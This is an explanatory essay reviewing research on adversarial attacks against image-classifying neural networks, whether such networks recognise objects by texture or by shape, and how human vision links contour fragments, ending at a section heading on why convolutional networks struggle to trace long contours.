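# Adversarial Fragility and Contour Integration in Vision Networks

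## What do adversarial images, texture bias and contour integration have to do with one another?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a network misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted its pixels up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the labels in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints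 the pair.

Many networks are also bad at contour integration, the linking of separate, aligned fragments. A person who looks at a field of scattered dashes will notice if a dozen of them lie end to end along a curve, although nothing joins them. This ability helps people find the outlines of objects.

Poor contour integration could plausibly contribute to adversarial fragility, though the two weaknesses may be unrelated. A network that cannot assemble an outline has to recognise objects by other features, most likely surface texture such as fur, bark or brickwork. Small changes to pixels may disrupt a texture more easily than an outline.

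### How a convolutional network takes in an image

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each first-layer unit multiplies the pixels in a small square, often three by three, by learned weights and adds up the results. The same weights apply at every position in the image. These units learn to respond to simple features such as edges at a particular angle or spots of colour. A second-layer unit takes in a three-by-three square of first-layer units, so it depends on a five-by-five square of pixels.

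A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In this bare design, the field widens by two pixels with each layer, so it would take 112 layers to span a photograph 224 pixels wide. Real networks need far fewer layers because they shrink the image between some of them, and each step in a shrunken image covers several original pixels.

Units near the output therefore have access to the whole picture, but they may not use it to follow outlines. Two edge fragments on opposite sides of an object first affect the same unit deep in the network, after many layers have summarised each neighbourhood separately. Ordinary training also scores only the label, so if fur is enough to identify the pandas in the training set, nothing in training pushes the network to trace their outlines as well.

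### How attacks and defences work

An attacker needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and training already supplies one. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as a network with weights θ gives a lower score to the correct label y for an image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as the search for the allowed change that raises this number most:

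$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Other norms are possible, such as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a budget means little unless the norm is specified.

Goodfellow and colleagues solved the problem roughly, in one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would make the network more wrong. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method's purpose is speed, and it does not look for the smallest change that would work. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, spends more computation on the same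 search:

1. Add a random perturbation, within the budget, to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel now lies further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step until the loss stops rising. Then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

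In symbols, with Π for the projection and S for the set of allowed changes, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

(The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it on several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), using 100,000 random starting points for each image. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging points might exist.

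Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is best read as an upper limit, since a stronger attack with the same budget can only lower it.

The most direct way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the procedure attacks the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed images their correct labels. The attack has to run afresh on every batch because the weights keep changing. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimum over a maximum:

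$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported that its best networks reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10 against attackers with full access to the network. It also found that networks had to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

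Gradient masking can make a defence look stronger than it is. If the loss is flat or jagged around an image, PGD cannot use the gradient to find damaging perturbations, even though they exist within the budget. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that networks trained on fast-gradient-sign images held up better against white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network's own gradients, than against black-box attacks, where the attacker does not. An attacker with more information should do more damage, so this reversed order indicates masking. The networks of Mądry and colleagues showed the expected order, with accuracies above 95% and 64% on the two datasets against the weaker black-box attacks. This is evidence against masking, but it does not rule it out.

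Attacks are computed to fool a particular network, whereas common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog are untargeted. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply these corruptions to ordinary test photographs. Training on random noise gave little protection against attacks when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, where the attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Adversarial training cut this to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel when a unit adds them up, but the changes in an attack are chosen to push the sum in the same direction.

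Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues against keeping the two kinds of robustness apart. He objects that pixel norms are a poor measure of what people notice, because a slight rotation, almost invisible to a person, produces a large distance in pixels. He wants researchers to look for networks that withstand perturbations, rotation, blur and occlusion all at once. This is a sensible engineering goal, but it makes the causes of adversarial fragility harder to find, because the noise experiment shows that a treatment aimed at one kind of damage can do almost nothing for another.

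### Texture, local shape and global shape

The panda's fur is a texture, a repeating surface pattern recognizable from a small area. An ear or the dark patch around an eye is local shape, which consists of edges, corners and parts that fit within a small region. Global shape is the outline of the whole animal and the arrangement of its parts. Cutting the photograph into tiles and shuffling them would destroy the global shape but preserve the texture and much of the local shape.

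Much of the discussion uses only two terms, texture and shape, which can mislead. A common test shows a network images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat filled in with the skin of an elephant, and counts how often the network classifies them by shape. A network that labels this image "cat" may have used only the ears. A network can therefore score high on shape without being able to join distant fragments into an outline, so evidence about texture bias is at best indirect evidence about contour integration.

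### How people join fragments into contours

In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists proposed that people group elements that follow a smooth path, a rule they called good continuation. David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess measured this grouping in 1993. They filled a display with Gabor patches, small striped blobs with soft edges, each with a single orientation. Most patches pointed in random directions, but a few lay along an invisible path and pointed along it. Observers could find the path even when the gaps were considerably wider than the patches, and even when neighbouring patches differed in orientation by as much as 60 degrees.

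*Contour integration*, a review by Hess, May and Dumoulin (2013), explains two details of the design that make the result hard to dismiss. The patches were no denser along the path than elsewhere, so people could not find the path by looking for crowding. People also found the path much harder to see when the experimenters turned every patch on it at right angles to the path, like the rungs of a ladder. The rungs carry as much information as patches laid end to end, and an ideal observer would do equally well with both, so the difference must come from the way human vision links the patches.

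A single long receptive field stretched along the path would pick up a straight row, but Hess and colleagues report that the performance of such a filter falls off with curvature much faster than people's does. A long filter that simply adds up its input would also fail if light and dark were swapped in every other patch, a change that barely affects human observers. A first-layer unit in a convolutional network starts by computing this kind of weighted sum, so making the filters longer is unlikely to give a network human-like grouping.

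Field, Hayes and Hess proposed instead that cells that detect orientation influence one another in a pattern they called the association field. A cell boosts the response of neighbours whose preferred position and orientation would continue a smooth curve through its own, most strongly when they are close and similar in angle. It suppresses neighbours that are unlikely to be responding to the same edge.

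The idea has held up, within limits. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic (2025), in *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*, measured how much contrast twelve observers needed to locate a path at several distances from the point of gaze. At 7 degrees, the spacing between patches hardly mattered. At 10.5 and 15.75 degrees, the contrast needed rose steeply as the spacing increased, and some observers could not do the task even at the highest contrast. They conclude that efficient, association-field-like linking is a property of central vision. Central vision is thus the standard when researchers compare networks with "human" contour integration.

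The search for a physical basis began in V1, the primary visual cortex, where each cell responds to edges at a preferred angle within a small receptive field. Kapadia, Ito and colleagues (1995), in *Improvement in Visual Sensitivity by Changes in Local Context*, recorded from V1 in alert monkeys while showing one bar inside a cell's receptive field and a second bar outside it. The second bar produced no response alone, but adding it to the first raised the response at 123 of 291 recording sites (42%) in at least one arrangement. At those sites, the median peak response was 2.3 times the response to the first bar alone. The effect was usually strongest when the bars were close together and in line. The second bar lowered the response at 26% of sites and made no significant difference at 32%. In a parallel experiment with people, an aligned bar reduced the contrast needed to see a faint target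 by up to 40%.

Anatomy fits this picture, since long horizontal fibres within V1 tend to connect cells whose receptive fields have similar orientations and lie in line. But this wiring does not seem to be enough. Li, Piëch and Gilbert (2008), in *Learning to Link Visual Contours*, showed two monkeys rows of one to nine aligned lines hidden among randomly oriented ones. Before the monkeys had learned to look for contours, V1 cells responded identically to all the rows. After training, longer rows produced stronger responses, beginning 100 to 120 milliseconds after the image appeared. The effect shrank when the monkeys were busy with another task and vanished under anaesthesia. Grzymisch, Grimsen and Ernst (2017), in *Contour Integration in Dynamic Scenes*, also cite recordings in which contour signals appear earlier in V4, a later visual area, than in V1, which suggests that V1 gets them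 partly through feedback. However, people can detect contours with over 75% accuracy in displays that last only 30 milliseconds, which is a little hard to reconcile with a large role for feedback.

A standard convolutional network has no connections between neighbouring units in the same layer or from later layers back to earlier ones. If contour integration in the brain needs both kinds of connection, as well as practice at the task, it would not be surprising for a network trained only to label photographs to do it poorly.

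### The hypothesis and its predictions

The proposed link between the two weaknesses consists of three claims:

1. Networks group contour fragments weakly over long distances.
2. Because of this, they classify objects largely by local cues such as texture.
3. Small perturbations can alter those local cues enough to change the answer.

Most of the evidence for weak grouping comes from artificial tasks such as Pathfinder, in which a network must say whether two dots lie on the same curve. Borji argues for the other two claims, that networks rely on texture and that texture is vulnerable to attack, in what he presents as a personal opinion piece. He reasons that convolution tends to capture texture because far more pixels belong to an object's texture than to its boundary, and that this "in part explains" why networks are susceptible to attack. He adds that shape largely survives an attack.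 In pictures of a panda after four different attacks on the network ResNet152, the edges stay almost intact when the perturbation is small.

The surviving edges are weaker evidence than they look, because a standard edge-detection program found them and the attack did not target that program. If a network did classify by outline, an attacker would compute a perturbation to disrupt its internal signals for the outline, and those might be as fragile as the signals for fur. The pictures do show that the information about shape is still there to use.

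Borji also comes close to the claim about grouping. He links the visual cortex's horizontal and feedback connections to contour tracing and perceptual grouping, and suggests that feedback may be the most critical element missing from current networks. But he attributes texture bias to the number of pixels texture occupies, which competes with the causal step in the second claim. If networks use texture because there is so much of it, a network with excellent contour integration might still use texture. Goodfellow and colleagues challenge the third claim by attributing adversarial fragility to the nearly linear way networks add up many tiny changes, which would make a network vulnerable whichever cues it used.

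If the hypothesis is right, existing networks with better contour integration should have higher robust accuracy under the same attack and budget. A correlation alone would be weak evidence, because networks also differ in size, training images and training method, any of which could raise both scores. A stronger test is to compare networks that rely on local cues to the same degree. If contour integration improves robustness by reducing that reliance, it should make little further difference to robust accuracy among these networks.

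Experiments that change one property and measure the others are more informative. If weak grouping causes texture bias and texture bias causes fragility, then improving a network's grouping, by adding lateral or feedback connections or by training it on broken outlines, should reduce its reliance on texture and raise its robust accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy should appear without adversarial training and under attacks strong enough to expose gradient masking. A gain against noise, blur or fog would not count. If the network groups well but still classifies by texture, that would be evidence that weak grouping is not the reason for texture bias. If it switches to global shape but remains just as easy to fool, that would be evidence that texture bias is not the reason for fragility.

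The experiment can also be reversed by starting with adversarial training. A network trained to withstand perturbations cannot depend on cues that perturbations easily alter, so it should rely less on texture. Its contour integration may not improve, however, because it could rely instead on broad patches of colour or bold local shapes. Even if contour integration did improve, robustness would be improving grouping, the reverse of what the hypothesis claims, or a third factor, such as a preference for coarse detail over fine, could be causing both changes. A network with high robust accuracy and poor contour integration would show that robustness does not require good grouping, though good grouping might still help.

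## Do vision networks recognise objects by texture or by shape?

In 2016, the evidence seemed to favour shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs also became sensitive to small differences in shape. The networks accounted for people's judgements of shape on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed. Two studies published in 2018 pointed to texture instead, and much of the later work has tried to establish what they measured.

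### Silhouettes, scrambled parts and jagged edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They first filled 40 object silhouettes with the surface texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with the stripes of a zebra. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for only five of the 40 images and the texture for only four. When only those two labels were compared, VGG-19 gave the texture label the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

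A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this experiment as showing that the networks "classified based on texture". That claim is too strong, because VGG-19 recognised neither object in most of the images.

The next experiments removed the competing texture. VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five answers for only two of 20 glass figurines and two of 40 outline drawings, all of which people name easily. It did much better with solid black silhouettes, recognising 20 of 40 by the same measure. This fits earlier work by Kubilius and colleagues, in which networks recognised about 40% of silhouettes. But VGG-19's score dropped to seven when the figures were white on black and nine when they were red on white, although the outlines had not changed.

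The errors suggested that VGG-19 was using small pieces of contour. It classified a bear with a simplified, straight-edged outline as a "warplane" or a "stretcher". Baker and colleagues tested this idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, altering each in two ways:

- They rearranged the object's parts, which kept most of the local contours but destroyed the overall outline. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. People who saw the pictures for one second named 23% of them, and 37% with unlimited time.
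- They kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. VGG-19 missed all six, while people named 92% of them after one second.

They concluded that such networks can use local shape but have no access to global shape. The contrast with people is striking, but six pictures and one network are a small basis for such a broad claim. The sawtooth edge also added local features while removing others. VGG-19 often labelled the pictures as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, presumably because the jagged edge resembled their fur. This shows that misleading local contours can override the global outline, but not that the network has no information about the outline.

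### The cue-conflict test

Silhouettes and line drawings look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so a network might fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this problem with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, including the elephant-skinned cat mentioned earlier. The images covered 16 categories, and the researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

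Human observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. If n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

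People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, became the standard subject for these tests.

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. They also used the term "texture" broadly. For manufactured objects, a texture picture often showed many copies of the object, such as bottles standing side by side. A network that answers "bottle" to an image repainted from this picture counts as using texture, but it may have recognised the shape of one small bottle.

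BagNets provided further evidence. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built them by modifying ResNet-50 so that no unit's receptive field exceeds a small square. A BagNet combines evidence from many such squares without using any longer-range spatial relationship between them. Geirhos and colleagues report that the correct ImageNet label is among the network's five most likely answers for 70.0% of images with squares 9 pixels wide, 80.3% with 17 pixels and 86.4% with 33 pixels, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 9-pixel square covers less than a six-hundredth of the picture.

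BagNets show that small patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 may work differently, since it has access to the whole image. The useful information in the patches also need not be texture, because a patch 33 pixels wide has room for an eye or the rim of a wheel.

### How much of the bias comes from training

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that the training images strongly affect whether a network uses local cues. The researchers first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter. This is evidence against the idea that convolution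 limits networks to learning local patterns.

The researchers then examined a standard step in ImageNet training, which cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and stretches it to full size. A small rectangle may contain plenty of an animal's fur but only part of its outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label. Training on the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tested.

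Changes to the colour and sharpness of the training images had a further effect. Each row of this table adds to the changes in the row above, and all the networks are ResNet-50s:

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
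| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent distortion, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The two middle columns are more informative than the shape bias itself. The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the network got better at using shape, not just worse at using texture. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture is a useful cue on ImageNet and would help explain why networks learn it.

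Architecture had less effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution. In attention, the content of the image determines which other positions the network draws information from. This version applied attention only within a small neighbourhood, and its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. The one with the highest score had recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it, but the network that best matched brain measurements scored only 20.3%.

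Hermann and colleagues also asked whether texture-biased networks discard shape or merely fail to use it. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the activity of hidden layers. From the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the classifiers recovered shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to recover from later layers, so some of the bias arises close to the output. The experiment does not show whether the recovered shape was local or global.

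### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerated the difference between networks and people. They point out that the transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of local shape, and that it covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network more of it to add up. They add that the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure observers towards shape.

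Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence for the point about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they masked out the texture behind the object and left the object unchanged. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so part of the original score must reflect how much of the picture the texture covered.

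Burgert and colleagues also object to the idea of making cues compete. A network might follow a striking texture in a conflict but manage perfectly well without it on normal photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived:

- For global shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold whole parts of an object.
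- For local shape, they shuffled a six-by-six grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation within surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

The photographs came from 16 categories, with 50 in each. Twenty people took part, and each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of the same observer's or network's accuracy on the originals:

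| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

EfficientNet is a convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between any two of them. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images to their captions, and its results were the closest to people's.

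Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They add that better training can reduce this reliance, since two ResNet-50s with the same architecture retained 28% and 62% of their accuracy. Modern training did not reduce it in every network, as EfficientNet retained only 24%.

The comparison between texture and shape is uneven because the alterations removed more shape than texture. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 ImageNet photographs, using measures of fine detail for texture and of edges for shape. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling the tiles of a six-by-six grid left only 18% of the shape. Even a network that relied on both cues equally would probably suffer more from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, which might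 further disrupt recognition. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and may introduce artefacts. They also point out that some modern training methods, such as blanking out squares of the image, resemble shuffling and may have prepared the networks for it.

Still, shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact. If texture alone were enough for ResNet-50, its accuracy should not have fallen by almost three-quarters. The false edges may explain some of this drop, but probably not all of it. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that networks recognise objects by texture alone, though it does not show exactly how much they use texture.

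Shuffling the three-by-three grid hardly affected people's accuracy, but the people in Baker and colleagues' experiment could name only about a quarter of the scrambled silhouettes, even with five times as long to look. The shuffled photographs were easier because they still contained recognisable parts, colours and surfaces. People can use global shape when they have nothing else, but they often do not need it. So this method measures how much an observer depends on a cue when other cues are available, and a small drop in accuracy does not mean that the observer cannot use the missing cue.

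The features a network depends on also vary with its task. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas.

### Measuring each cue separately

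In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more problems with the cue-conflict images. Style transfer gives no control over the strength of each cue, so a keyboard repainted with elephant skin may no longer look like a keyboard. The researchers asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the textures in the cue-conflict images, kappa was only 0.29.

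They also compared networks' accuracy on the shapes in cue-conflict images with their accuracy on edge drawings and silhouettes. Categories that were easy in the cue-conflict images tended to be easy in the edge drawings, but there was no such relationship with silhouettes. This suggests that even the "shape" answers used to measure shape bias depend mainly on local edges.

Their main objection to the formula is that a ratio hides how well a network uses either cue. Suppose that one network's answers match the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2%. A second network's answers match the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. The formula gives both the same shape bias:

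$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

The first network recognised neither the shape nor the texture in nine images out of ten, while the second recognised one of them in every image. Shape bias can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If the second network's texture score fell from 20% to 5% and its shape score stayed at 80%, its shape bias would rise from 80% to 94%.

Another problem with the usual test is that it considers only a small set of categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it may get credit for "cat" because "rabbit" is not on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the ImageNet labels, the average convolutional network matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

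REFINED-BIAS replaces cue-conflict images with images processed to isolate either shape or texture. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images per category. People agreed much more on these images than on the cue-conflict images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

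The network ranks every label for each image, and the score depends on where the correct label comes in the ranking. If r is that rank and N is the number of images, then

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}} \qquad \text{texture sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

A correct label in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2 and in hundredth place 1/100. For three images with these ranks, the sensitivity would be about 0.50, although ordinary accuracy would be only 33%. Kim and colleagues still calculate a relative score, but they report it alongside the two sensitivities:

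$$\text{texture preference} = \frac{\text{texture sensitivity}}{\text{shape sensitivity} + \text{texture sensitivity}}$$

A standard ResNet-50's strong preference for texture disappears on this test, falling from 0.77 on the cue-conflict images to 0.49.

Shape and texture now come from different categories, so the value of 0.49 depends on which ones the designers picked and should not be treated as the true value. They deliberately chose categories that networks and people could recognise, and a harder set of shapes would push the preference back towards texture. Texture still had an advantage in ordinary accuracy, as the average convolutional network identified 63% of the texture images and 46% of the shape images. The test does show that the well-known preference for texture is sensitive to the choice of images, and that a standard network can identify many objects when shape is the main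 cue available.

Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately has clearer benefits. In one experiment, the researchers stored ResNets at progressively lower numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As the networks degraded, their shape preference on cue-conflict images rose, but their sensitivities to shape and texture on REFINED-BIAS both fell, which is a far more plausible description of a network that is losing accuracy. The researchers also compared 32 ResNet-50s with different training and found that those more sensitive to both cues tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, which suggests that a network can use one cue well without using the other badly.

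Some of the evidence that REFINED-BIAS works is less convincing. Kim and colleagues expected four families of training methods to increase shape preference. REFINED-BIAS detected a significant increase for all four, whereas the cue-conflict images showed no significant change for two of them. This result supports REFINED-BIAS only if those expectations were right. Some of the families also had only three networks each.

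The definition of shape is the more important limitation for contour integration, because it includes both an object's silhouette and its distinctive smaller structures. An iPod and a comic book, for example, are both rectangles, and the detail inside distinguishes them. A network could have a high shape sensitivity because it recognises the hands of a clock, without following the clock's outline.

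### Separating local shape from global shape

A test of global shape has to change the arrangement of an object's parts without changing the parts themselves. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, did this with animal silhouettes. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. The resulting animal's legs and back each look normal but do not belong together. *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*, a news account of the study, reports that these "Frankenstein" figures confuse people but not networks.

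This experiment is better controlled than the scrambled-parts one, because it leaves most of the contour untouched. But Doshi and colleagues point out that the alteration has no effect on symmetrical shapes, and that plain black figures may hide subtle differences in arrangement. Insensitivity to rearrangement is also only indirect evidence about recognition. A network could classify the altered figure correctly from its parts and still use the arrangement in a picture where the parts were ambiguous.

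Doshi and colleagues built visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made from the same 16 square tiles. For instance, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The researchers made them with a diffusion model, a program that creates a picture by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. At each step, the program estimated what noise to remove from each arrangement, and the researchers combined the two estimates so that the picture developed into both animals at once.

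A network that looked only at the contents of the tiles would have to give both pictures the same label, so it could never get both right. The configural shape score (CSS) uses this fact by giving credit only when a network, f, correctly labels both pictures in a pair:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

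Here x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾ are the two pictures, y⁽¹⁾ and y⁽²⁾ are the correct labels, and the expression in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would score 1 in 81, or 1.2%.

The scores of the 86 networks varied widely, and the best came close to human performance. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, although the best of them classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Their low scores rule out the possibility that networks identify the animal from small features that appear where two tiles meet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same type that learned to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although their accuracies on ImageNet are almost the same, at 76% and 75%.

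Shape bias correlated only moderately with CSS (0.64), accounting for about 41% of the variation. Training on repainted photographs, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all increase shape bias, but they had little or no effect on CSS. Networks can thus score much higher on shape bias without getting noticeably better at using the arrangement of parts.

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2 to find out how the successful networks do it. DINOv2 is a transformer that learned from images without labels and scored 61.1%. It divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. When the researchers let each patch draw information only from patches one or two steps away, its CSS collapsed, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones, almost nothing changed. The low-scoring transformer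 trained on labels depended less on distant patches. Both transformers can therefore use long-range connections, but training determines how much they do.

ResNet-50 has no attention layers to block, so the researchers compared its internal responses to pairs of images. Two pictures of different animals made from the same tiles produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal made from different tiles. This remained true through the last layer. In the high-scoring transformer EVA-CLIP, the pattern was the same in the early layers but reversed in the later ones.

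The anagrams also have weaknesses. They look like black paintings on a grey background, which is unusual for ImageNet, so ResNet-50 may do poorly partly because the style is unfamiliar. Requiring two correct answers also makes a low score look worse than it is. A network that was right about each picture independently 41% of the time would score only about 17%, even though guessing would be right about a single picture just 11% of the time. ResNet-50 may therefore have some sensitivity to arrangement. The top networks also learned from much larger collections of images, so it is difficult to say whether their higher scores are due to the size of the collection or the method of training.

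### Which claim about local features survives

The claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture is too strong. It relied on images in which texture covered the background and often contained small shapes, and the preference for texture nearly vanishes on the images that Kim and colleagues prepared. Researchers still disagree about the wording. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) write in *When Models See Wholes* that current networks often rely heavily on "local texture cues", while Burgert and colleagues would call many of the same cues local shape. Both descriptions treat the features as local, which is the point that the experiments support best.

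The claim that convolution makes networks local is also too strong, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 easily learned to recognise large letters made of small ones. There is good support for the narrower claim that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training rely mostly on features that fit within a small part of the image, including both texture and local shape, and make little use of how those features are arranged. This applies to ResNet-50 and related networks but not to every vision network, since some transformers perform nearly as well as people on the anagrams.

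This changes the second step of the proposed link between contour integration and adversarial fragility. If weak grouping makes a network depend on local cues, those cues could just as well be shapes such as ears and wheel rims as textures such as fur and bark, so any argument that local cues are fragile has to apply to both. The success of some transformers on the anagrams does not show whether they can group contours, because the animals in those pictures have largely unbroken outlines. A network can learn where the legs are in relation to the head without joining separate fragments into a line.

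## Why is it hard for a convolutional network to trace a long contour?

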